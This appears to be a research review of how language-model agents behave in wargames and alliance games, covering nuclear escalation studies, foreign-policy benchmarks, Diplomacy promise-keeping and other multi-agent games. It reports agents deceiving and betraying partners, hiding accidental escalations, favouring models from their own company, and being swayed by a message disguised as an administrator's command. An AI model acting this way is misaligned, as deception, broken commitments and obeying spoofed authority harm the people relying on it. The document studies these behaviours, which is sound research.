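Some specialists doubt that games between models are worth much. Panda and Reddie argue that wargames exist to study human judgment under pressure, and that games played by language models produce data about language models. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that a model holds no grudges and does not forget as people do, although both affect how real crises unfold.

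These objections are strong against using the simulations to forecast what governments will do, but much weaker against using them to test agents that may one day act for governments or firms. Panda and Reddie accept that researchers can learn about the models themselves from the games, and Cohen makes an exception for anyone who expects models to take over strategic decisions from humans. League and Dawson base their defence on that possibility. They would define a wargame as a way to study how decision-makers think, whether or not they are human. On this view, if an agent deserts its ally more often than a person would, that is a finding about the agent rather than a failure to imitate people.

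A test of this kind has to resemble the conditions in which the agent will work, with the same model, instructions, memory and available actions. Keeping the model the same is hard because companies update their models, sometimes mid-study. League and Dawson suggest running models on local machines, where they stay fixed. But this rules out the newest commercial models, which may be the ones that decision-makers use, so researchers would have to check whether local and commercial models behave alike.

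There is also no record of correct decisions to score the agents against. League and Dawson suggest comparing a model's choices with a calculated best choice, which is easy to work out for a simple alliance. In the earlier example, A loses 3 points for breaking its word, enough to make fighting the better choice. If it lost only 1, A should stay out. Researchers could give an agent the payoffs from that example and vary only this penalty. An agent that fights in both cases is giving its promise more weight than the payoffs justify, or is not weighing the losses at all. An agent that stays out in both will desert its ally even when it loses more by deserting than by fighting.

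## Do agents follow partners into escalation?

There is no known experiment in which LLM agents promise to defend one another and one then pulls the others towards war. The evidence on entrapment is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from a study in which the allies exist only in the prompt, two older simulations in which agents could form alliances, and a benchmark in which single models give advice.

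Adl and Williams come closest to studying agents inside a working alliance. In their Greenland game, however, the strongest member threatens a weaker one, so the game mainly tests whether agents resist a partner rather than whether they follow one against an outsider. They estimate a separate set of preferences for each of the 48 combinations of model and role. This method could in principle distinguish a loyal ally from an agent that is aggressive in every role.

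### Payne's nuclear crises

The most detailed evidence comes from Payne, who tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. One player was State Alpha, which had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other was State Beta, which had a larger army and a leader with a high tolerance for risk.

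Payne numbered the rungs of his ladder from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war). Diplomatic, economic and conventional moves go up to 100. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target is 450, and a threat to destroy cities is 850.

The side that escalates further gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces. The models could not see the rule that ties territory to escalation, but they saw its results every turn, so they could have learned it.

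The seven scenarios include a race for minerals, two contests between a rising and a declining power, and a test of alliance leadership.

### Escalating to keep allies' trust

In the alliance scenario, each leader reads that three allies are watching the dispute as a test of its resolve and that four regional partners are deciding which side to join. Both players get the same prompt, so each believes it will lose its allies if it shows weakness. But no ally can leave in the game, because the program tracks only things such as territory, forces and accidents. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), nevertheless mentions a fragmenting alliance that a hostile third party exploits.

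In this scenario, the leader is already in a dispute of its own and may escalate to impress its allies. This reverses the direction of entrapment, since no partner starts a crisis or asks for help. The scenario is relevant to Snyder's argument that a state becomes firmer towards its opponent when it fears losing allies, as he thought Britain did before 1914.

Payne ran the scenario three times, with very different results.

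| Players | Highest rung reached | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850, a threat to destroy cities | 16 turns | Claude won |
| Claude and GPT-5.2 | 575, a nuclear attack on a base in the enemy's homeland | 19 turns | Claude won |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | 125, an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 40 turns | Neither side won outright |

In the third game, one side, played by GPT-5.2, slowly lost territory for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. It wrote that its objective was to "preserve alliance credibility while avoiding a conventional fight" on its opponent's terms. It thus took its allies' opinion seriously but did not conclude that it had to escalate.

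The reasoning that Payne quotes from the other two games is mostly about the rival. Gemini, playing State Beta, justified a nuclear demonstration by citing the reputation for refusing to be intimidated that its leader's profile gave it. Claude wrote that the moment had come to break its opponent's resolve. Payne quotes only selected passages, so the models may have mentioned allies elsewhere. Still, the model that wrote about its alliance in the quoted passages also escalated least.

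The alliance warning did not make GPT-5.2 more aggressive than usual either. Its highest moves ranged from 125 to 250 in the alliance games and from 175 to 450 in the contests between a rising and a declining power. With so few games, this difference could easily be chance. The other scenarios are also a poor comparison because State Alpha's profile lists "alliance cohesion" among its leader's main concerns in every game. Measuring the effect of the allies would require running the same dispute without mentioning allies anywhere in the prompt.

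### Nuclear use without concessions

The models escalated readily across all the scenarios. The table shows the share of each model's fourteen games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | Tactical use (450 or higher) | Strategic threat (850 or higher) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
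| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice by accident, when the program raised its moves of 950 and 725 to 1,000. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more severe one.

Published figures for nuclear use differ. Payne reports tactical use in 95% of games, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats. The escalation ladder may explain some of the discrepancy. Its rungs at 850 and 950 are threats, so a player can pass the rung for tactical use without firing a nuclear weapon.

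The rates also look lower when counted by move. GPT-5.2 made about 280 moves, and Payne's figures imply that it chose 450 or higher in at most 16 of them, or 6%. It still did so at least once in most of its games, because a long game gives a player many chances to make a rare move. The rate per game matters more to an ally, since one such move may start a war that the ally must join or refuse to join.

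No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which sit below zero and range from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest move any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of moves. Payne suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The game's rules are a simpler explanation for why concessions were unattractive, but they probably don't explain why no model made even a symbolic one. A concession loses ground whenever the opponent does anything harsher, and the game doesn't reward peace. But returning to the start line also loses ground in that situation, and the models chose that move 45 times.

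This matters for alliances because a partner's concession is often what gets an ally out of the partner's crisis. In the island dispute, A could avoid both war and desertion if B agreed to return the island. If B never gives anything back, A must either go to war or desert B.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory then won. The deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour far more than the other models'.

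| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline | Average move, no deadline | Average move, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 78 | 200 |

The win rates exclude games between copies of the same model. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

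In one game, GPT-5.2 faced a threat to its regime and mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 19 of 20, it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. The program then escalated these by accident into full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the deadlines came with different scenarios. Some scenarios strongly encouraged nuclear use. The first-strike prompt includes the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in the regime-survival prompt the leader is asked to consider all options despite the nuclear taboo.

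The race for minerals is better evidence. Its prompt does not mention nuclear weapons but sets a deadline after which the winner takes everything. GPT-5.2 still escalated to between 450 and 725 in its two games and won both. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that it was behind and had no later turn to recover.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* found a similar pattern. War broke out in 65% of its baseline games and in every game where the players knew when the game would end. Game theorists would expect a known ending to weaken cooperation, because nobody can punish an attack made in the last round. Players who foresee that attack also have less reason to hold back in the round before.

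States often have to decide under time pressure whether to keep their promises to allies. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum in 1914, and each power feared that its enemies would mobilise first. None of Payne's alliance games had a deadline like this, so GPT-5.2's restraint in them is a poor guide to how it would act with its allies watching and little time left.

### What kind of partner such an agent would make

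Payne's games show how the models behave in their own disputes, but they include no ally that could follow a partner into war. They are therefore evidence about B, the partner that starts the crisis, and much less about A.

An ally could not always predict an agent's moves from its announcements. Claude did what it had signalled in 84% of its low-level moves, but it went further than it had signalled in 70% of moves in the middle range, between 200 and 500, and in 60% of moves above that range. In one game, it announced that it would deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward and instead threatened its opponent's cities. An ally that had agreed to support the deployment would have been backing a far more dangerous threat.

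Gemini did what it had signalled half the time, and otherwise sometimes did more and sometimes less. GPT-5.2 matched its signals 75% of the time, and it did less than it had signalled more often than it did more. Of the three models, GPT-5.2 would have been the least likely to surprise a partner by escalating, at least when there was no deadline.

Accidents would make the ally's decision even harder. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the player that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. Payne's prompts invited players to consider revealing their accidents, but no player told its opponent, and opponents tended to interpret the accidents as deliberate aggression. That player's ally might also mistake an accident for deliberate aggression and refuse to help a partner it now considered reckless, or it might join a war that a quick explanation could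 have stopped.

The models in Payne's study made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. An ally's promise to defend its partner is also a conditional threat to the opponent. If C's agent de-escalated as rarely in response, a firm promise would commit A to B's fights without preventing many of them.

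Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, and that conclusion depends on the comparison. A rate of 10% would mean the threats worked fairly well, while 40% would mean they made matters worse. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them, so the overall figure mostly reflects how opponents responded to one unreliable player.

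Believing each other did not help the players much either. In the game between two copies of Claude, each rated the other highly credible, yet they began making nuclear moves on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. Payne infers that credibility can speed up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game stayed at a low level of escalation for all forty turns. The two games used different scenarios and each was played only once, so they cannot isolate the effect of credibility.

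### Older simulations with alliances

Among older studies, Hua and colleagues' WarAgent (2023) comes closest to testing entrapment, because its country agents could make and break defence pacts. In seven runs of the 1914 crisis, the agents formed alliances much like the historical ones. Hua and colleagues compared each run's alliances, mobilisations and declarations of war with the historical record.

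A close match would mean that allies escalated together, but would not show that their alliances were the reason. The models may have recognised 1914 despite the changed country names. Hua and colleagues also did not rerun the crisis with the same countries and no alliances, so it is unclear whether the German agent would have fought without a promise to Austria-Hungary.

Later studies can avoid scenarios whose outcomes are already known. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* based its scenarios on possible future conflicts, although it measured legal and moral harm rather than loyalty to allies.

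Rivera and colleagues' nation agents could also form alliances, though these carried no duty to fight. Each run began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no triggering event. All five models escalated at first under all three conditions, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* notes that none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

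The runs with no triggering event are the most useful here because the agents escalated even though nobody had attacked and no ally needed defending. An agent that behaves this way could end up fighting alongside its partner for reasons other than following it into the war.

Rivera and colleagues analysed escalation by model and starting condition, but did not report whether two nations that had formed an alliance then escalated together. A reanalysis of the game logs could test whether a nation was more likely to act against a country that its new partner had just attacked. It would have to account for the possibility that nations choose partners that share their enemies.

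The basic finding does not depend on those five old models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 with twelve later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Newer models have since overtaken those twelve as well.

### The nuclear benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI

The newest evidence covers more models but does not include interaction between agents. On 3 December 2026, the AI company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, announced the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. In 76 of its 151 scenarios, the model decides how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate, choosing between no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force.

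In Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers. Scale AI stresses that the results do not rank models by their fitness to advise on nuclear decisions.

The benchmark does not test whether a model would defend an ally. Its scenarios leave out present-day alliances so that the researchers can put different countries in the same position, and the possible answers do not include consulting an ally. Jensen and colleagues recognise the gap, since they list extended deterrence, a nuclear state's promise to protect others, among the ways a crisis can escalate.

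Alliances can affect a model's answer even when the prompt doesn't mention them. In one published example, the prompt was about whether Japan should build nuclear weapons and did not mention the United States. ERNIE's answer recommended against it, partly on the grounds that American protection already gave Japan a credible deterrent. The alliance came from the model's general knowledge, and the answer assumed that the United States would keep its word. A researcher who uses real countries therefore cannot remove an alliance by leaving it out of the prompt.

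GPT-5.2 was tested in both this benchmark and Payne's study, which allows a rough comparison. In the benchmark, it chose a nuclear threat in 15% of its answers and almost never chose nuclear use. In Payne's games, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use 64% of the time. The questions, available moves and counting methods all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. But it does show that a low rate of nuclear advice in single questions does not guarantee restraint in a long crisis with an active opponent.

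In the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the less forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. If a model's readiness to escalate does not predict how it approaches arms control, it may not predict its loyalty to an ally either.

### Entrapment or a general readiness to escalate?

None of the four main studies meets all the conditions for showing entrapment.

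| Study | Could one agent promise to defend another? | Could that partner cause the crisis? | Was there a matching crisis without the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | No, the allies were only described | No | No |
| Hua and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rivera and colleagues | They could ally, but with no duty to fight | Yes | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | No, a single model gave advice | No | No |

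The studies provide good evidence that models often escalate for reasons unrelated to a partner. Rivera and colleagues' agents escalated without provocation. GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games changed much more with the deadlines than with any mention of allies. In the benchmark, the rate of nuclear threats and strikes averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

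These designs do not show whether a promise adds to this readiness. An agent that seldom starts a fight might still join every fight its partner starts, and none of them would have revealed this.

Adding an ally to a simulation introduces another player who can communicate, as well as the alliance's promises. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* found that war rose from 65% to 81.3% of games with more players and fell to 42.5% when the players could communicate. A researcher who compared a two-player crisis with a three-player one could therefore mistake the effect of the extra player or of communication for the effect of the alliance.

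The right fix depends on why an agent escalates. If it joins its partner's wars because of its promise, a narrower promise should keep it out of some of them. If it would escalate in any crisis, rewording the treaty will make little difference, and the principal would do better to change the model, its instructions or its authority to use force. On present evidence, a principal should check for this general tendency first, because several studies have found it and none has yet isolated the effect of a promise.

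Payne's code is public, so his design could be adapted for the missing test. It would need a third player with a defence promise and a rule for how two allies' moves combine against one opponent. Payne plans follow-up work that includes crises with several parties and extended deterrence, and he writes that some of this work is already under way.

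## Do agents stand by their allies?

Researchers have better evidence on whether agents keep agreements than on whether they follow partners into war, because several games let agents make deals and then break them. None of these games tests a mutual-defence promise, but they record whether agents deliver the help they have offered, and some show how agents' behaviour changes when they know which round is the last. Other studies examine what models advise a state to do when it faces a threat.

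### What models recommend

Before building the nuclear benchmark, the team at CSIS and Scale AI tested models on a wider range of foreign-policy decisions. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) put 400 scenarios to seven models. A hundred of the scenarios concern alliances, each with two possible answers. One is always balancing, which means that a state builds up its own strength or joins others to counter a threat, and the other varies by scenario.

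| Alternative to balancing | What the state does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagoning | Sides with the strong or rising power | 36 |
| Power maximisation | Arms and acts aggressively to gain dominance | 33 |
| Buck-passing | Does nothing and hopes that others will respond | 31 |

In one published scenario, a rising state is expanding its forces and challenging the world's dominant power. Its neighbour can balance against it, to stop it dominating the region, or support it in the hope of a better place in a new order. The researchers used real countries in both roles, including unlikely pairs such as Britain as the rising state and Germany as its neighbour. Each alliance scenario had about 120 versions on average, so the researchers averaged the answers within each scenario before combining results across scenarios.

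All seven models chose balancing more than 70% of the time. Mixtral 8x22B chose it 8.63 percentage points more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini was more likely than the others to recommend buck-passing to China, Britain and Russia. Qwen2 72B chose power maximisation more often than any other model, at 6.67%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1 gave similar answers. The differences between models on alliances were not statistically significant.

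In *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) added an eighth model, DeepSeek V3, which recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports no statistically distinct pattern for DeepSeek outside the escalation scenarios, so its advice on alliances did not stand out. All eight models date from 2024, and newer ones have long since surpassed them.

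A model that answered at random would choose balancing half the time. Power maximisation was an option in only 33 scenarios, so Qwen2's 6.67% means it chose that option in about a fifth of them.

A preference for balancing is also different from loyalty, because a state can balance by arming itself without any ally. Buck-passing is abandonment only if the state has promised to help. The alliance scenarios therefore show whether a model would oppose a threat, but they provide little evidence about whether it would keep a promise once opposing the threat led to serious losses.

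The benchmark's 100 scenarios on cooperation come closer to testing this, because 25 of them ask whether a state should break an agreement it has already made. Across all 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the cooperative answer most often, in 91.72% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B gave the uncooperative answer most often, in 18.59%. These figures combine breaking agreements with declining to join or enforce them. If all the uncooperative answers fell among the 25 scenarios about breaking agreements, Claude chose to break the agreement in about a third of them and Llama in about three-quarters. If the answers were spread evenly, the rates were about 8% and 19%. A separate figure for those 25 scenarios would be more useful here than the results for the whole set on alliances.

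### Promises in Diplomacy

A model that recommends keeping an agreement may still break its own. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested models' conduct by having them play the board game Diplomacy. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centres, and a power wins by holding 18. Every army and fleet has the same strength, so a lone attack on a defended province fails, but an attack supported by a second unit succeeds by two to one. Players seldom have enough units in the right places, so they bargain for each other's support. An order to support another power's unit is the game's nearest equivalent to military aid.

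Duffy and colleagues tracked four models for eight games each, and the model under study always played France. After each round of negotiations, one copy of GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. A second copy then compared the promises with France's next orders. It counted a promise as broken if France attacked a power it had promised to leave alone, helped another power attack it, or failed to do what it had offered.

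| Model | Support | Offence | Defence | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 74.4% | 62.3% | 34.1% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 59.8% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.8% | 61.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Mistral-Small | 76.0% | 78.1% | 28.7% | 23.2% |

The table shows the share of each type of promise that the model broke. Offensive promises are to attack a third power together, and neutrality promises are to stay out of a conflict. The name "Defence" is misleading because the category includes both promises of protection and non-aggression pacts, in which a player promises only not to attack. The 19% to 49% in that column is therefore not the rate at which France deserted an ally under attack.

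Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of all its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Part of the gap arises because every model broke most of its offensive promises, and nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were offensive, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. But if Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. Most of the gap comes from Gemini's much better record of keeping its promises of defence and neutrality.

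All four models broke promises of support and joint attack far more often than other promises. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises they can easily keep and break those that most restrict their freedom. This fits the idea that allies desert when helping requires a large sacrifice. However, a player, like a state, can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas keeping a promise of support requires giving exactly the right order at the right moment.

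### Betrayal or error?

Duffy and colleagues call all these broken promises betrayals, but some were probably mistakes. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Models rarely gave support orders, and those they gave were often invalid.

The prompt made it harder for the model to support an ally's units than its own. It listed each unit's legal moves and the support that unit could give to France's other units, but the model had to work out how to support another power's units. If France promised to support an Italian army and then wrote an order that the engine could not use, Italy got no help, and the judge could count this as a betrayal. Changing the prompt raised Mistral-Small's success rate with support orders by 18%, which suggests that disloyalty was not the only problem.

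Memory is another possible cause. Before writing its orders, each model summarised the negotiations for its own later use and was told that it would not see the full log again. If the summary left out an agreement, the orders might therefore not reflect it.

The same summary could help separate betrayal from error, since it had to state which moves the model had agreed to make and whether it intended to make them. Researchers could count a broken promise as betrayal only where the summary shows that the model meant to break it, and attribute the rest to forgetting or incompetence. The published rates do not separate the two, because the second judge worked only from the promises and the orders.

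At least one case looks deliberate. In autumn 1906 of the game's calendar, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened war unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908. France's private diary listed the positions it would gain and showed no sign of confusion about the orders.

A stricter definition would exclude accidents such as a bungled support order. *Fig* (2026), which describes a system for eliciting behaviours such as deception and sabotage from groups of agents, counts an act as betrayal only if the agent abandoned a commitment and gained a strategic advantage by doing so. But this test is too narrow for abandonment, because an agent that deserts its ally out of fear and ends up worse off has still abandoned it. In Diplomacy, researchers can check from the positions on the board whether the agent could have helped.

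The judging adds further uncertainty. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, but most messages may be easy to classify. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two figures imply that the judges would have agreed on about 68% of the messages by chance. All three judges were also GPT-4o at different randomness settings, so they could share the same mistakes.

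It is also unclear how far the rates apply beyond this set-up. They come from only eight games, and France's neighbours and temptations differ from those of the other six powers. The opponents were mostly small, weak models, which agents may be more willing to betray. When Kimi-K2 played Turkey against the stronger model o3, which played Russia, it gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. Russia took the city and went on to eliminate Turkey. Two games do not establish a pattern, but they suggest that an agent's reliability may depend on whether its partner can retaliate.

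The standard prompt gave each power the goal of "world domination" and told it to expand aggressively. An agent that breaks a pact under this prompt may be following its principal's orders.

Some evidence suggests that agreements restrained the players. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that o3's good relations with other powers made it reluctant to take their territory. When they removed all negotiation, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.65 points with negotiation. This is consistent with their suspicion, but Kimi-K2 may have benefited more from being able to negotiate.

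### Reliability in other games

Newer models keep more of their agreements in a simpler game. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player game of conquest on a map of 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and sees only the territories it holds or borders. Players negotiate in private, and nothing enforces their deals. They can also send troops to reinforce an opponent's territory, so they can promise each other specific help. The first player to reach its objective wins, which limits how long any alliance can last.

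The researchers had 40 students and staff at their university play 82 games against AI opponents. They then ran the same starting positions with only AI players, drawn from six models.

| Player | Agreements kept | Negotiations with a deceptive message |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 70.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 31.2% |
| People | 65.4% | Not measured |

People were significantly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap between people and the average agent is small enough to be due to chance. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes people as significantly less reliable than the agents. The paper's figures also cannot be compared with the rates for states at war, because they include deals to share information or not to attack, which are much easier to keep than a promise to fight.

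Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its partners more often than the average agent but also kept more of its agreements. Both are possible because a player can hide that it wants its partner's territory and still send the troops it promised this turn. An ally that judged Gemini only by how many agreements it kept would therefore underestimate the danger.

The agents also promised support far more often than people did, 0.38 times per deal compared with 0.06. In Diplomacy, promises of support were among those that models broke most often, so the rate for this type could be lower than the 70.2% average. People may have avoided the problem by promising less.

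When O'Neill and colleagues prompted agents in this game to deceive where necessary, the agents' share of wins rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Limiting an agent to a single partner reduced its share to 16.7%. A developer who tuned agents only to win would therefore have a reason to make them more deceptive and less attached to one ally.

Agents may break fewer promises when the promised action is easy to carry out. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game in which each agent decides how many of 20 tokens to contribute for the group's benefit. A Qwen model made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, roughly ten times the rate of any other model. Even that rate is far below those in Diplomacy. Players in the token game only had to write down the right number to keep a promise, so mistakes were unlikely. The stakes also differed, because they had no chance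 to conquer a partner who had left its border open.

Agents may also favour others built by the same company, even without a promise to support them. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran 999 games modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven agents talk in private and vote one another out over five rounds, and the eliminated agents then choose the winner. Betraying a partner can therefore hurt an agent later, because the partner may help decide the final vote. Murphy found that agents were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist built by the same company as themselves, although the players had anonymous names. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and too small to distinguish from zero for Anthropic's. In a crisis, a similar effect might lead an agent to favour an opponent that ran on a related model over an ally that did not. Murphy cautions that the stakes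 were low and that the behaviour may not generalise. The published logs contain the private conversations and every vote, so researchers could use them to measure how often agents kept their pacts.

An outsider may be able to weaken a coalition by manipulating its members. In another of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of talks to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message disguised as a command from the game's administrator shifted attitudes more than twice as far as the best of these methods. The six targets were all copies of Mistral-Small, and a friendlier attitude towards Turkey does not necessarily change a power's orders in the game. But alliance theory does not account for a member abandoning its allies because it mistook an enemy's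 message for an instruction.

### Why a known end undermines an alliance

Games with a last round raise a further problem. Suppose A and B face a series of crises and each needs the other's help every time. Giving help lowers an agent's payoff by a net 2, as in the earlier example, where A lost 6 by fighting and gained 4 by saving B. Receiving help raises it by 5. If both help, each gains 3 per crisis. If A deserts while B helps, A gains 5 and B loses 2. If neither helps, both get nothing.

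Now suppose both know that the tenth crisis will be the last. When it comes, A has no future help to lose, so it saves 2 points by deserting, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both desert. Both can foresee this in the ninth crisis. Helping in the ninth would not secure help in the tenth, so they desert in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth crisis, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it implies that the alliance fails at the start, although both allies would have gained 30 points by keeping it to the end.

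The argument relies on the strong assumption that each ally cares only about its own points and is sure that the other does too. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the other's selfishness can sustain cooperation until near the end, because a selfish player gains by letting its partner think it might be loyal. The argument also fails for alliances that don't depend on a promise. If A values saving B more than what it would lose by fighting, A would help even in the last crisis.

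If nobody knows which crisis will be the last, loyalty can pay. Let *δ* be the chance that another crisis follows the present one, and suppose that B will never again help A after a desertion. By deserting, A saves 2 now and loses 3 in every later crisis. The expected number of later crises is *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ and so on, which adds up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Loyalty is therefore at least as good as desertion if

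2 ≤ 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is the same as *δ* ≥ 2/5

In general, helping is worthwhile only if *δ* is at least the net points lost by helping divided by the value of receiving help. If *δ* is 0.9, A can expect nine more crises, and deserting would lose it 27 points to save 2. If *δ* is 0.3, deserting would lose it only about 1.3 points, so it deserts. An agent that values later points less than present ones behaves as if *δ* were lower, so theorists call this a condition on patience.

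This lost future help is one part of *r*, A's loss from breaking its word. In a final crisis, A has no future help to lose, so only the reactions of its other partners can still give it a reason to keep its promise.

### War between rivals

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Maxim Chupilkin tested whether knowing when a game will end changes how the players act. The two players are rivals who face no outside threat and have not promised to defend each other, so the game measures whether they refrain from attacking, not whether they would help an ally. In each round, a player either attacks or does nothing. A player does best by attacking a peaceful opponent, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if it does nothing while the other attacks. The first attack ends the game.

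Four models each played 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games. Every game had a limit of ten rounds, but the two players in the baseline condition did not know this. In one of the other conditions there was a third player, in another the players were told that there were exactly ten rounds, and in the last they could send messages. The shares of games that ended in war, calculated for each model from the published totals and differences, were as follows.

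| Model | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Claude Sonnet went from no wars to war in every game once the players were told which round would be the last. Of the 80 games with a known end, 60 had a war that began in the first round, and only one had a war that began in the tenth. Many players explained their attacks by backward induction, and one Gemini player reasoned from round ten back to round one before attacking immediately.

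That reasoning does not strictly follow from the rules, because an attack ends the game and forfeits whatever the remaining rounds are worth. Suppose points add up over the rounds, with 3 for peace and 5 for attacking a peaceful opponent. In round nine, attacking earns 5, while keeping the peace earns 3 plus whatever mutual attack is worth in round ten. If mutual attack is worth 0, attacking in round nine is better, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. If it is worth 2.5, keeping the peace earns 5.5, and the players do better to wait until the last round. Chupilkin gave the players only a ranking of the outcomes, which allows both cases.

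War eventually breaks out 100% of the time in either case, but its timing can distinguish the two. The early attacks suggest that many agents applied the textbook argument without checking whether it fitted. They may also have assumed that only the final outcome counted, in which case the argument does hold. An agent that learned about alliances from the same textbooks might likewise desert its allies earlier than its own interests required.

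Wars were common even when the players did not know the end, and 51 of the 52 baseline wars began in the first round. Patience alone does not secure peace, because a player must also expect its opponent to be peaceful. Suppose that each round has a 50% chance of leading to another, that a player loses 2 if it does nothing while under attack, and that mutual attack is worth 0. Lasting peace is then worth 6 in total. If *p* is the chance that the opponent is peaceful, keeping the peace is better when

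6*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 5*p*, which is the same as *p* > 2/3

With two opponents, both must be peaceful. If they decide independently, the player needs to be about 82% sure of each to be about 2/3 sure of both. This may be why war became more frequent with a third player. Similarly, a member of a larger alliance may desert because it doubts one partner, even if it trusts the rest.

There were fewer wars when players could send messages, but almost all of the reduction happened before any message had been read. Players chose their action and wrote their message at the same time, and saw each other's messages only from the next round. Of the 34 wars in this condition, 33 began in the first round, as did nearly all the baseline wars. Chupilkin attributes the reduction to reassurance and trust, but the players seem to have responded to the prospect of communicating, or to the altered wording of the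 prompt, rather than to a promise from the other side.

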